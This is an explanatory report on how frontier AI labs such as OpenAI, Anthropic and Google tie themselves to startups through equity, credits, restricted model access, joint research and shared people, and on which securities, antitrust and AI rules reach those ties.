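# Frontier AI labs' ties to startups, and the rules that do and do not govern them

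## What ties labs have with startups, and why they matter

In November 2025, OpenAI led a $15 million first funding round for Red Queen Bio, a startup that develops defences against biological weapons that people might build with AI. Seetharaman reported in *OpenAI backs startup aiming to block AI-enabled bioweapons* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and one of its directors, Nicole Seligman, received shares through the same deal. The startup is primarily responsible for what it does with the lab's money and models. Whether the lab is also responsible depends on the terms of the deal and on laws written mostly with other situations in mind.

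OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best-known frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. A tie is any lasting link between such a lab and a startup. Not all ties are financial, and some close ones involve no shares.

### The kinds of tie

The simplest tie is equity. The lab buys shares, which give it a claim on the startup's future value and sometimes a vote or a board seat. Besides Red Queen Bio, OpenAI has backed Valthos, a New York company that makes biosecurity software. TechInformed named the investor in Valthos as OpenAI's Startup Fund, so even an ordinary shareholding may be held under a slightly different name from the lab's own.

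Credits are prepaid use of a lab's models or of a cloud provider's computers, which a startup receives in place of cash. Anthropic offers $500,000 worth to each company in Y Combinator, a Silicon Valley programme that funds and coaches startups, without asking for shares, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic are giving away millions in computing power*. OpenAI has offered larger sums in exchange for a SAFE, a simple agreement for future equity, under which credits given now turn into shares at a later funding round. Startups can spend credits only with the company that issued them, so they can't use them to buy a rival's model. The credits' face value also probably overstates what they cost the lab, since it is based on list prices rather than the expense of running the computers. Labs also give credits to public bodies. When the British government put £100 million into a biosecurity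 laboratory in October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic added up to £200 million in credits and model access, but no cash, as Stan (2026) reported in *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic*.

A lab can also let a startup use a model that the public cannot get, or a version that refuses fewer requests. Labs often call this restricted access "trusted access". In May 2026 OpenAI began sponsoring the use of GPT-Rosalind, its life sciences model, by developers it had vetted. Among the first was Fourth Eon Biosecurity, which builds software that screens orders for synthetic DNA so that suppliers can refuse dangerous ones. In *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*, OpenAI described free access and help with launching products, but did not mention a stake in the companies.

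In joint research, staff from the lab and the startup work on the same problem and exchange know-how. In January 2026, OpenAI took part in the first funding round of Merge Labs, a developer of brain-computer interfaces. It also committed to collaborating with the startup on "scientific foundation models", large models that researchers can adapt to many scientific tasks (OpenAI, *Investing in Merge Labs*, 2026). A startup may have more than one such partner, so someone who looks only at the lab that invested could miss the others. Goodwin (2025), the law firm that advised Red Queen Bio on its funding, described its client as a partner of frontier labs, in the plural.

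Shared infrastructure means computers, software, accounts or suppliers that both the lab and the startup depend on. Google's cloud business offers startups credits worth as much as $500,000. It also lets them try Gemini models early and sometimes puts them in touch with engineers from DeepMind. A startup that uses all of these runs its business on Google's computers and Google's model, so a fault or security breach there could affect both companies.

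Finally, a lab and a startup may have people in common. Altman co-founded Merge Labs while leading OpenAI, which invested in it. OpenAI says he did so "in a personal capacity". Such overlap need not mean that anyone acted improperly. An OpenAI spokesperson said that the executives with a personal interest in the Red Queen Bio deal took no part in approving it. But an overlap can outlast the deal, and it can exist where the lab has invested nothing.

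Real arrangements mix these kinds of ties. OpenAI's link with Merge Labs combines equity, joint research and a shared founder, so classifying it only as an investment leaves out the other two ties.

### Cloud companies fund labs, and labs fund startups

Much of the public argument about AI partnerships concerns a different sort of deal, in which a cloud company such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft funds a lab. These deals are far larger. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) announced $110 billion of new investment, $50 billion of it from Amazon. The total was roughly 7,000 times the size of Red Queen Bio's first round.

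The best public evidence on partnership terms comes from this upper level. Staff of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) studied three partnerships, using the agency's power to demand information from companies: Microsoft with OpenAI, Amazon with Anthropic, and Google with Anthropic. The FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) reports that the cloud companies obtained, to varying degrees, equity and a share of revenue, rights to be consulted, some exclusive or preferential treatment, and access to technical and financial information. The labs had to spend a large portion of the investment on the investor's cloud services, which the staff called circular spending.

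The staff warned against extending their analysis even to all other partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers, so their findings are not evidence that a lab holds the same rights over a startup it funds. Their list is still useful as a set of things to look for in a startup's contract. Like the big deals, credits send spending back to the company that provides them, because a startup can't use them anywhere else.

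A lab's position also changes between the levels. Anthropic depends on the cloud companies. In its filing for a stock market listing, it called them "investors, customers, distribution partners and competitors" and warned that they can see its prices and commercial terms, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*. A startup that builds a product on Claude, Anthropic's model, and later finds Anthropic selling something similar could describe Anthropic in much the same words, but it would have less bargaining power. Anthropic, by contrast, has kept votes from many of its backers. The cover of its *Form S-1* (2026) discloses that the holders of its non-voting Class N shares are mainly strategic business partners. Startups still have some bargaining power while labs compete for them. One founder told the Wall Street Journal of rival offers of cloud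 and model credits that in some cases totaled more than $3 million, about the size of an average American seed round.

The levels also overlap. Google is a cloud company, an investor in Anthropic and, through DeepMind, a frontier lab. In the first half of 2026, 48% of Anthropic's revenue came through cloud companies that resell Claude, keep a fee and pass on the rest. A startup that buys Claude through its Amazon account therefore depends on both Amazon and Anthropic, though it may have signed a contract with only one of them.

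### Sensitive fields, dual use and the governance gap

Most ties between labs and startups matter mainly to investors and competition authorities. A lab that gives credits to a maker of accounting software has created little more than a commercial relationship. A tie matters to more people when the startup works in a sensitive field, meaning one where misuse or failure could cause grave harm or intrude on basic rights. Work on pathogens, weapons and brain data all fits this definition. A pathogen can kill people who never dealt with the company, and a leak of brain recordings harms the people who trusted the company with their data.

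Many sensitive fields involve dual use, meaning that the same knowledge or tool can be used to help or to harm. Red Queen Bio's founders plan to map the biological threats that AI makes possible and prepare medical countermeasures in advance. A good map of threats would help defenders decide what to work on first, but it could help attackers do the same. The company says it never makes or isolates dangerous pathogens and never does dangerous gain-of-function research, which makes a pathogen more harmful or more transmissible, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI-backed Red Queen Bio designs antibodies with AI*. That commitment removes the most obvious physical hazard if the company keeps it, but it doesn't settle who may see the map.

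A governance gap is a risk that a tie between a lab and a startup creates or moves, and for which no rule makes either of them answerable. A risk the startup would have run without the lab does not count, nor does one for which a law already binds the startup or the lab, even if the relationship looks uncomfortable.

### What a rule can attach to

Every law needs a trigger. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) compares rules triggered by AI models, by companies and by uses of AI. Rules on uses are one kind of rule on activities, and a study of labs' ties to startups must also cover rules triggered by transactions.

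A rule on models applies to those with a given property, most often the amount of computing used to train them. The European Union's AI Act singles out "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", and an American executive order, since revoked, used the label "dual-use foundation models". LawAI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* points out that these phrases are not synonyms. The Center for Data Innovation notes that the European Commission may amend the Act's thresholds, while California's SB 53 requires only a yearly reassessment. Ball and Ramakrishnan's main complaint is that training compute is a poor proxy for danger. SB 1047, a Californian bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. That same month, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that almost certainly fell below that threshold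 but beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics. Ties between labs and startups add a further difficulty, because a startup may combine a lab's model with its own data, software and laboratory equipment, and the result can do things that the lab never tested.

Rules on companies avoid some of this because they depend on who is developing the technology. Ball and Ramakrishnan sketch a law for any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research and development. They see it as an advantage that such a high threshold spares small firms, and for encouraging competition it is. But the threshold also excludes nearly every startup tied to a lab. Red Queen Bio, for example, has raised $36 million in total, less than 4% of that annual figure. A law could still cover such a startup by counting it together with its investor, but laws usually do this only for affiliates,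 meaning companies where one controls the other or both are under common control. A minority stake often doesn't give the investor control, and a gift of credits almost never does.

Transaction rules, such as merger control and the screening of foreign investment, apply when someone buys shares, assets or certain rights. They tend to cover the closing of the deal more closely than what the parties do afterwards. An agreement to supply a restricted model may involve no such purchase for an authority to review.

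Activity rules bind whoever does the regulated activity, so a company that handles a listed pathogen or tests a drug on people must satisfy the regulator no matter who its shareholders are. This is the strongest reason not to presume a gap in the rules. For example, Red Queen Bio plans its first clinical trials for 2027, and long-standing drug law will govern them. But activity rules ordinarily bind the company that acts, not the company that supplied the means. They may also apply too late, when someone makes or tests a substance, even if the risky step was designing it on a computer. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that legislators who regulate uses of AI must foresee them, which gets harder as models become more general.

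One of Ball and Ramakrishnan's examples shows how a risk can escape all of these rules. In it, a developer has a powerful model that can act on its own but lacks dangerous, non-public knowledge of biology, and a much weaker model that has that knowledge. Either might be tolerable alone, but the danger lies in using them together. Ball and Ramakrishnan put both models inside one company and conclude that the law should look at the company as a whole. A tie between a lab and a startup can instead divide the combination between two companies. If the lab supplies the capable model and the startup holds the biological data, a law aimed at large developers covers only half of the combination. Rules on transactions and activities may not apply either if the parties exchanged no shares and nobody has yet made anything in a laboratory.

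### The labs' case and the critics' case

Labs argue that the risk is coming anyway and that defenders should get the best tools first. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, described the Red Queen Bio investment as a way to make the whole ecosystem more resilient, and called "more technology" one of the best ways to reduce risk. OpenAI makes the same case for restricted access, which it says gives vetted defenders advanced capabilities while keeping controls on those capabilities. Olivia Scharfman, a biotechnology fellow at the Institute for Progress, a think tank, gave independent support for the urgency when she told the Wall Street Journal that attackers can take as long as they like to develop a weapon, while defenders do not have years to design a countermeasure. More ordinary startups also benefit, because credits let them build things they could not otherwise afford.

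This is a good argument for getting capable models to defensive companies early, but a weaker one for the lab also owning part of the company. Fourth Eon's arrangement suggests that access and ownership can be separated. Still, an investor bears a risk that a supplier avoids, and a startup needs cash for salaries as well as access to models.

Critics say these ties give labs reach and profit without matching responsibility. Konduparty reported that when OpenAI offered Y Combinator companies credits in exchange for future shares, investors and others worried about founders' control, dilution of their holdings and dependence on one supplier. Lina Khan, then chair of the FTC, warned that big technology firms' partnerships can create lock-in, deprive startups of key inputs and expose sensitive information, though she was speaking about cloud companies' deals with labs. The advocacy group Americans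 for Responsible Innovation (ARI) argues that no American law requires a frontier developer's safety practices to be adequate for the risks, and that each of the three leading developers has retreated from or worked around its own commitments in the past two years.

ARI's complaint is about how labs run themselves, but it can be extended to their ties with startups. If no outside standard obliges a lab to keep its promises about its own models, then its promise to vet and monitor a startup that uses those models is no more binding, unless a contract or some other law makes it so. The critics therefore have the stronger argument about accountability, even if the labs are right that the defensive work is worth doing. Whether a particular tie is dangerous depends on its details.

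### Questions to put to any tie

The order matters, because it is hard to say which law covers a relationship before knowing what the relationship is.

1. Which ties exist between the lab and the startup, through which legal entities, and what does each side give?
2. How much influence does the lab gain, whether through votes, through the startup's dependence on its models, or through what it gets to see?
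3. What can the startup now do in a sensitive field that it could not do before, and what does the lab gain there?
4. Which computers, software and suppliers do both rely on, and what happens to each if one of them fails?
5. Who has a personal interest on both sides, and did they stay out of the decisions that affected it?
6. Does merger or investment-screening law reach the deal?
7. Do frontier AI laws, or the lab's own published safety framework, cover what the startup does with the model?
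8. For which remaining risks is neither party answerable, and what contract term would make one of them so?

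## Finding out which ties exist

No public register lists the ties between labs and startups. An outsider has to piece them together from records that companies, courts and journalists made for other purposes, and no one type of record covers every kind of tie.

### What each kind of record shows

Announcements are the easiest place to start. They usually give the date of a deal, its main investors and the total raised. For credits, restricted access and joint research, they are often the only public record, because those ties need not involve a sale of shares. But companies choose what to announce. They seldom publish the size of a lab's stake or the rights that come with it, and have little reason to announce that a tie has ended.

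A company that sells shares privately in the United States usually files Form D, a short notice to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) that it is relying on an exemption from registering the sale. The notice is due within 15 days of the first sale. It lists the seller's name and address, its directors and executives, the amount sold so far and the number of investors, but not the investors' names. If OpenAI bought shares in a startup, the form would be filed under the startup's name and need not mention OpenAI. The list of directors is the most useful part, because a lab employee on it suggests that the lab has a board seat. Some startups never file, because they rely on a different exemption or neglect to. If a lab gives a startup credits and gets nothing in return, no securities are sold, so no form is needed.

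State company registers record when a company was formed, where it is and who manages it. They can link entities that share an address or an officer, but the officials who keep them often don't check what people file, so an entry proves little more than that someone filed a document. Nongaap's *OpenAI Startup Fund*, an article in a financial newsletter, gives an example from 2023. In April, a California filing listed the manager of the entity that ran OpenAI's venture fund as a company formed that same day. In May, the fund's Form D listed Altman as the manager. Nongaap based a theory of concealment on the mismatch, but a mistaken or bogus entry would also explain it.

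Court exhibits can include contracts, emails and lists of shareholders that companies would not publish by choice. They are better evidence than a complaint, which contains only one side's allegations. But somebody has to sue first. Even then, a judge may seal the commercial terms, and each side picks the documents that help its case.

Journalists can find ties that companies don't have to disclose on any form. In an early investigation, The Information counted at least 16 companies in which OpenAI's fund had invested, and reported that OpenAI was offering perks and early access to win places in funding rounds. The early access was itself a tie, and it would not have appeared on a Form D. Press counts go out of date quickly, though, and readers usually can't check the anonymous sources behind them.

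The other party's filings can also reveal a tie. Cape Fear Advisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, found that SpaceX's prospectus names Anthropic as the customer for a cloud agreement worth $1.25 billion a month. But filings can omit even large deals. One with CoreWeave, a listed cloud company, reportedly worth $6.8 billion, appeared in a CoreWeave press release but in none of its SEC filings. The absence of a much smaller startup deal from a company's filings is therefore weak evidence that the deal doesn't exist.

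### The OpenAI Startup Fund

OpenAI's venture fund is probably the best documented of any lab's, but its reported figures still take some work to reconcile. The Information described a $100 million fund launched in May 2021. By May 2023 the fund reported $175 million in commitments, the sums its investors had promised to supply. By early 2024 it reported more than $325 million in gross assets, according to Primack of Axios. Gross assets reflect the current value of a fund's holdings, and early stakes in startups can rise a lot in two years, so the higher figure does not mean that investors put in another $150 million.

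The number of investors is harder to determine. Nongaap found 14 on the fund's Form D of May 2023, but 742 "beneficial owners" on its Form ADV, which investment advisers file with the SEC. The counts may differ only because one investor on the Form D could be a vehicle that pools money from hundreds of people. Either way, 14 is not a safe estimate of how many people have a financial interest in the fund.

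According to OpenAI, none of the $175 million was its own money, and ThePrint reported that the company was not an investor. In a venture fund, limited partners supply the money and a general partner decides where to invest it. This fund's limited partners were outsiders, including Microsoft. Altman personally owned the general partner, and OpenAI did not. A filing of March 29, 2024 showed that control had passed to Ian Hathaway, a partner at the fund since 2021. Reuters' *OpenAI removes Sam Altman's ownership of its Startup Fund* (2024) noted that the arrangement had prompted questions, because OpenAI marketed the fund much like an ordinary corporate venture arm while Altman raised the money and made the investment decisions.

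Quartz quoted a statement in which OpenAI called Altman's role temporary and said that it involved "no personal investment or financial interest". This is possible, since a person can legally control a fund without having a right to its profits. But control matters even without profit. The New York Times reported, in a passage that Nongaap quotes, that some OpenAI directors worried that Altman was using the fund to avoid oversight by OpenAI's nonprofit. Much of the coverage of the fund's transfer has one origin. Quartz and The Decoder's *Sam Altman has handed over control of OpenAI startup fund* both relied on Axios for OpenAI's explanation, so their agreement adds little evidence.

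A fund that carries a lab's name can therefore run on other people's money and be controlled by someone who doesn't answer to the lab as the fund's owner. The Information suggested that the fund could still benefit OpenAI and Microsoft by tying young companies to OpenAI's models and Microsoft's cloud, which would bring both companies revenue whoever owned the shares. A startup in the fund may have a practical tie to OpenAI through its use of the models, while its financial tie is mostly to Microsoft and the other outside investors.

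The fund has also raised money through special-purpose vehicles (SPVs), legal entities that investors typically use to pool money for a particular investment. OpenAI Startup Fund SPV I's *Form D* (2024) dates from February 2, 2024, and OpenAI Startup Fund SPV II's *Form D* (2024) from April 25. The SEC's index pages for the two filings list the same San Francisco address and the same two exemptions, one for sales without public advertising and one for funds open only to wealthy "qualified purchasers". Neither vehicle's name indicates which startup it was meant to fund. *OpenAI Startup Fund Raises $15M* (2024) reported that the first vehicle raised $10 million and that the second raised $15 million from two unnamed investors.

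After that, the public tallies differ. VCPost's *OpenAI Startup Fund Secures Additional $5 Million in Latest Funding Round* (2024) assigned another $5 million to the second vehicle. Ithildin's *OpenAI Startup Fund SPVs*, an anonymous compilation, assigns $5 million to a third vehicle and $25 million to the second. Its figures for the first five vehicles add up to $129.2 million, whereas F4 Fund's *OpenAI Startup Fund Research* gives about $114.2 million for five vehicles as of December 2024. The totals probably differ because sellers can amend a Form D as they raise more, so the total depends on which version someone read. Ithildin also lists a sixth vehicle, which had reported no sales when it first filed in August 2025. For an exact total, the latest amendment for each vehicle is more reliable than a database.

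### Which investments are OpenAI's own

OpenAI now invests its own money too, so "OpenAI-backed" can mean that the investor was either OpenAI or its Startup Fund. The named investor was OpenAI in the Red Queen Bio and Merge Labs deals, and the Startup Fund in the Valthos deal. Databases do not always label the investor reliably. For example, F4 Fund lists Merge Labs among the Startup Fund's investments. OpenAI's announcement is better evidence than a database, but only the startup's shareholder records would settle which legal entity holds the shares.

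The clearest case of OpenAI investing its own money is much larger and is not in a sensitive field. In 2026 OpenAI set up a joint venture called The Deployment Company to help businesses adopt its software. The Decoder's *OpenAI raises over $4 billion for new enterprise deployment venture* reported that OpenAI was putting in $500 million, with an option to add up to $1.5 billion, and would reportedly hold shares with extra votes.

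The Startup Fund may be changing in the same direction. According to Everything Startups' *OpenAI Startup Fund*, reports in August 2026 described a second fund of $400 million with OpenAI as its only investor. If that is right, a startup that says the OpenAI Startup Fund backed it could have taken either outsiders' money, through the first fund, or OpenAI's own, through the second, so it helps to ask which fund invested and when.

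### Anthropic and Google

Much less is public about Anthropic's stakes in startups. The best-known fund bearing its name is the Anthology Fund, which Menlo Ventures launched with Anthropic in 2024. Menlo, an investor in Anthropic, put up the $100 million, and Anthropic offered the startups credits and access to its models. A startup in the fund therefore has an equity tie to Menlo and a credits tie to Anthropic, which need not own any of it. Anthropic has also bought shares in startups directly. In April 2025 Goodfire, a startup that studies the inner workings of AI models, named Anthropic among the investors in a round that Menlo led. In both cases an outsider could learn of the tie from the other party.

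Anthropic's stock market filing is of limited help for finding its ties to startups. The filing lists subsidiaries, which would not include a startup in which Anthropic holds a few percent.

Alphabet, which owns Google and DeepMind, is a public company, but its accounts report its stakes in private companies as totals rather than one by one. It also invests through several arms, including the venture firms GV and CapitalG, so a search for "DeepMind" would miss most of Alphabet's holdings. GV names many of its companies on its website but doesn't say how much of each it owns.

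Only very large stakes stand out in public accounts; a few million dollars in a biosecurity startup would be too small to pick out from the totals. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* quotes a filing in which one investor raised the value of its Anthropic shares by about $50.5 billion in one quarter. Even so, Nolan (2026), in *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic*, expected the full size of Amazon's and Google's stakes to emerge only from Anthropic's own listing.

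### What a listing adds

Under US securities law, a private company must not deceive the people who buy its shares, and it usually files a Form D when it sells shares. It doesn't have to publish its accounts, a list of its investments or its dealings with its own executives.

A company that lists its shares must publish audited accounts and its most important contracts. Regulation S-K, the SEC's disclosure rulebook, has also long required a public company to describe any transaction above $120,000 in which the company takes part and a "related person" has a material interest. Related persons are the company's directors and executive officers, anyone who holds more than 5% of a class of its voting shares, and their immediate families. The company must name the person, describe the interest and the sum involved, and explain how it reviews such deals.

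The rule on insiders is more useful than the rule on contracts for tracing ties to startups. A company files a contract only if the contract is important to the company, and a $15 million investment is about a thousandth of one percent of Anthropic's stock market value. The insider rule's $120,000 threshold is low enough to cover a deal of that size, provided that an insider has a material interest in it. The rule doesn't cover an executive's shares in a startup that has no dealings with the lab.

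Anthropic's filing shows how much an IPO can reveal. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, went through 33 exhibits, including financing agreements with Amazon, Google and the chipmaker Broadcom. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO* reported from the filing that Amazon's stake may not exceed 12%, and that Amazon has no votes, board seat or right to send an observer. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* found that Dario Amodei, the chief executive, received $1.15 million from a share buyback in 2025. The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026) compared seven of Anthropic's earlier drafts, which are also public, and found that the first did not include the special share giving the founders 50.1% of the vote. But companies may black out terms that they treat as confidential and not material, and Rijo found that Anthropic had withheld the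 revenue targets on which some of Google's funding depends.

Anthropic is now a public company and has to report regularly. It submitted the first draft of its IPO filing confidentially on June 1, 2026, filed publicly on October 26 and began trading on Nasdaq on November 19. It sold shares at $83 and ended the first day worth about $1.3 trillion, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic shares jump 17% after record Wall Street listing* (2026). OpenAI announced its own confidential filing in June, Fortune (2026) reported. It is still private and plans to list in 2027, according to Deutscher's *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (2026).

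OpenAI's prospectus may disclose the Red Queen Bio deal once it becomes public. A company listing for the first time generally has to disclose dealings with insiders from its last three financial years, so a prospectus filed in 2027 should cover November 2025, when Altman and Seligman received their shares. If their interests were material and the sum was above the disclosure threshold, OpenAI will have to describe them.

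### Common errors

The total of a funding round can include other investors' money, so it shouldn't be mistaken for the lab's contribution. OpenAI led Red Queen Bio's $15 million round, but that doesn't mean it paid $15 million. The headline figure for the Deployment Company was more than $4 billion, while OpenAI's reported initial share was $500 million.

Another mistake is to call a customer a partner. According to Rijo, Anthropic's filing came with case-study images for Walmart, PayPal, the drugmaker Lilly and others. The images are evidence that these companies use Claude, but not that Anthropic has a stake in them or a say in their research. Nearly 12,000 organisations spend at least $100,000 a year with Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*, and most of them presumably buy products that are available to anyone. A customer is worth a closer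 look if it gets something that others can't, such as a restricted model, free credits or a joint research team.

Individuals' stakes are the easiest to miss. Even a complete list of OpenAI's investments would leave out Altman's and Seligman's shares in Red Queen Bio, because OpenAI doesn't own them. The startup's Form D would name Altman or Seligman only if they were among its directors, executives or promoters. A thorough search therefore includes the names of the lab's founders, executives and directors, and any funds or family trusts through which they invest.

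## Measuring how much influence a tie gives

An investor's percentage stake in a company is a poor guide to its influence. Amazon's shares in Anthropic carry no votes, but Amazon still matters a great deal to Anthropic because it supplies computing power and resells Claude.

An ownership percentage measures a claim on a startup's value. If a buyer pays $100 million for the startup, someone with 5% of the ordinary shares gets at most about $5 million. Influence, by contrast, is the ability to change what the startup does or make some choices harder for it. A lab can get influence by holding a board seat, having a clause in a contract, supplying something the startup can't easily replace, or seeing its confidential information.

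### The FTC's study

The terms that create influence are usually confidential. The FTC's study of cloud partnerships is valuable because the agency could compel companies to disclose them. In January 2024 it sent orders to Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic under section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which it can use without suspecting anyone of breaking the law. The companies sent material through September 2024, and FTC staff published their report in January 2025, after removing or disguising commercial secrets.

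Under the orders, the companies had to provide their agreements, including side letters, and the reasons behind them. They also had to disclose how far each company influenced its partner's product launches, prices and hiring, what the companies discussed at regular meetings, and what senior managers had written about exclusivity. The staff could then compare public statements with internal documents. At least one cloud company had said publicly that it negotiated its investment separately from the lab's promise to buy cloud services, but the internal documents suggested that more than one company saw the two as linked.

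Because of the confidentiality rules, the staff often wrote only that "at least one" partnership contained a term, which shows that the term exists but not how common it is. The partnerships have also changed since 2024.

### Board seats and consent rights

A director votes on the company's strategy, its budget and its choice of chief executive. An observer attends the meetings and usually reads the same papers, but has no vote. Microsoft had an observer at OpenAI until 2024, and was still due to receive information from OpenAI after giving up the seat. The investor Reid Hoffman was a director of both companies for more than three years.

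Consent rights are vetoes over particular decisions, such as selling the company or issuing new shares. An investor gets them by contract, so they needn't be proportional to its stake. A lab with 3% of a startup and a veto over its sale has more say in that sale than a 15% shareholder without a veto.

The FTC staff also described some weaker rights, which companies had used to differing degrees. At least one partnership let the cloud company's executives advise the lab, and at least one gave the cloud company advance notice of important decisions. Advance notice of a planned sale gives an investor time to make its own bid. If the investor is also the startup's main supplier, it can warn the founders that selling to a rival would end their discount.

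### Exclusivity and spending commitments

An exclusivity clause stops a company from dealing with its partner's rivals. At the time of the study, Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider. A parity clause is milder. It lets the company deal with others but not offer them better terms. At least one lab had to keep the models on its partner's cloud as good as those it sold directly. It could not launch a new model on its own service first, or use a better version to draw customers away from the cloud company.

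In a spending commitment, the company promises to buy a set amount from its investor. According to press reports that the staff cited, Anthropic agreed in 2023 to spend $4 billion on Amazon's cloud over five years, about as much as Amazon was then investing. A commitment like this weakens competing offers, because the company owes the money even if it finds a cheaper supplier. It also protects the investor. One cloud company wrote internally that it could resell or use the computers it had built for its partner if the partner failed.

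### Early access and dependence on one supplier

Early access to a model gives a startup a head start over its competitors. It also gives the lab influence over the startup, even if the lab makes no threats. If getting each new model a month early is the startup's main advantage, its founders will hesitate to criticise the lab publicly or launch a product that competes with it.

Dependence grows as a company builds its software around one supplier. Programs written with Nvidia's CUDA software run only on Nvidia's chips, and programs written with Amazon's equivalent run only on Amazon's, so changing chips can mean rewriting code. FTC staff tried to estimate how long changing cloud providers takes. OpenAI announced its move to Microsoft's cloud in July 2019, and 17 months later an engineer edited some of its public code with the note "move to azure". This suggests that such moves can take a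 long time, but the evidence is weak because one edit to an old project doesn't show when the main work finished.

Shortages of computing power make startups more dependent on their suppliers. In 2023 one cloud company wrote internally that it could not serve a growing number of startups that needed short bursts of computing power. During a shortage, a startup can't credibly threaten to leave its supplier, because other suppliers may not have room for it.

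### Sight of confidential information

Some cloud companies learned a great deal about their partners' businesses. At least one received weekly revenue trends and updates on customers, and at least one planned to train its own models on the outputs of its partner's model. Some partners could place engineers on each other's teams, and one company called these employees "the primary vehicle" for passing on technical knowledge.

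A supplier can learn a lot even when no contract gives it a right to information. Cloud companies that sell many developers' models through one service can see which models customers use. The staff found that at least one compared the use of its own models with that of outside models and used the comparison to make business decisions. It could do this with any developer on the service, including those in which it had no investment. Similarly, a lab can see how much each startup uses its models and when demand jumps. The lab's data policy and the contract determine whether it may also read, keep or train on the startup's requests.

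### The staff's concerns and the commissioners' dissent

FTC staff raised three concerns about the possible effects of these rights. Cloud companies might favour their partners when computing power or skilled engineers are scarce. Labs might find it too costly to change providers. And cloud companies might use what they learn from a lab to build products that compete with it. The staff did not conclude that any of this had harmed competition, and said measuring such effects was beyond the scope of their report.

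Two of the five commissioners objected to this part. In *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, Ferguson (2025) says he voted to publish the report because the public deserved to know how the partnerships worked. But he argued that a quick study of three deals could not support predictions about the industry or even about the deals themselves. He advised readers to skip the section on concerns or treat it with "tremendous skepticism". He still wanted the agency to prevent large technology firms from controlling AI developers in order to blunt a competitive threat.

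Holyoak (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, joined that dissent and suggested also studying whether contracts between AI companies include design requirements that restrict what consumers can say or see. She was worried about political censorship, but a supply contract can shape a product in other ways. For instance, a lab's usage policy may determine which questions a startup's biology software will answer, even if the lab owns no part of the startup.

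The dissent does not undermine the staff's account of the contract terms, which is the valuable part for measuring influence. The three concerns are best treated as questions to investigate in each deal.

### What carries over to a small startup

In the FTC study, the investors supplied computing power and got access to the labs' models. When a lab is the investor, it supplies the model to the startup and may get feedback, usage data or scientific results in return. A startup that accepts credits has less bargaining power than Anthropic had, so it will often have to accept the standard terms that come with them. A lab with small stakes in hundreds of startups has little reason to send someone to all their board meetings.

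The study's combination of investor and supplier does apply to labs and startups. For example, if a lab's engineers help build a startup's product, they will learn how it works, much as the embedded staff in the study did.

A director or regulator examining a startup could also reuse the agency's questions, asking for every side letter, a record of regular meetings with the lab, and an account of who influences launches, prices and hiring. They would learn far more from the answers than from the list of shareholders.

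### The Y Combinator offers

In May 2026 Altman, a former president of Y Combinator, offered every startup in its current group $2 million in OpenAI credits in exchange for future shares. He made the offer at a private event and later confirmed it on social media. The Daily Star's *Altman offers $2 million in AI credits to Y Combinator startups* put the number of startups at roughly 169, so the credits would be worth about $338 million at list prices if all of them accepted. Altman described the plan as an experiment with small teams that spend heavily on AI instead of hiring more people.

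The founders were already giving up a share of their companies to join Y Combinator, which invests $500,000 in each startup. It gets a fixed 7% for the first $125,000, and the remaining $375,000 turns into shares later. OpenAI's stake would come on top of this, leaving less for employees and later investors.

Anthropic, which asked for no shares, raised its offer to Y Combinator startups from $30,000 in credits to $500,000. OpenAI also revised its terms, to $500,000 in free credits and up to $1.5 million more for startups willing to give up shares. Two summaries of the same Wall Street Journal story disagree about which lab moved first. The Decoder reported that OpenAI matched Anthropic's offer, while Inc. Russia described Anthropic's offer as a response to OpenAI's revision. By July, founders could get $1 million in credits from the two labs without giving up any shares. Y Combinator takes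 about 800 companies a year, so The Decoder calculated that the two labs could hand out up to $800 million in free credits annually.

Some investors still advised against the optional part. *Don't Trust OpenAI, "This Is Your Final Warning"* (Liverance, 2026) reported that in June the investor Jason Calacanis gave Y Combinator founders what he called a "final warning" on a podcast against trading equity for OpenAI's tokens. He had earlier suggested that OpenAI could watch what the startups were building and copy the successful ideas into its own free products. His suggestion is not evidence that OpenAI had done so.

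### How large a share the credits buy

OpenAI's original offer used an uncapped SAFE, according to The Daily Star. Y Combinator's *The SAFE* explains that a SAFE converts into shares automatically at a priced round, in which investors agree on a price per share. "Uncapped" means the agreement sets no maximum valuation for the conversion, so the more the startup is worth by then, the smaller OpenAI's share.

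If the credits count at face value, the SAFE converts at the same price new investors pay, and no other term changes the result, OpenAI's share is the value of the credits divided by the startup's post-money value. Post-money value includes the new investment and all converted shares. With $1.5 million in credits and a post-money value of $25 million, OpenAI's share would be 6%.

| Post-money value of the round | Share for $1.5 million in credits | Share for $2 million in credits |
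|---|---|---|
| $25 million | 6% | 8% |
| $60 million | 2.5% | 3.3% |
| $150 million | 1% | 1.3% |

A cap on a SAFE's conversion value guarantees the investor a minimum percentage of the company, at least until the startup issues more shares, according to Mondaq's *Giving Away the Farm with SAFEs*. An uncapped SAFE has no such minimum, which is good for founders who expect their company's value to rise quickly.

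But an uncapped SAFE may later gain a cap. Y Combinator's *Download the Safe* lists one standard form with neither a cap nor a discount, and that form has a "most favoured nation" clause, which lets the holder adopt better terms if the startup later gives them to someone else. If OpenAI used this form and the startup then sold another investor a SAFE capped at $15 million, OpenAI could claim the same cap. Its $1.5 million would convert into 10% of the company before the priced round. If new investors then bought 20% of the company at a post-money value of $25 million, OpenAI would own 8%, compared with 6% without the cap.

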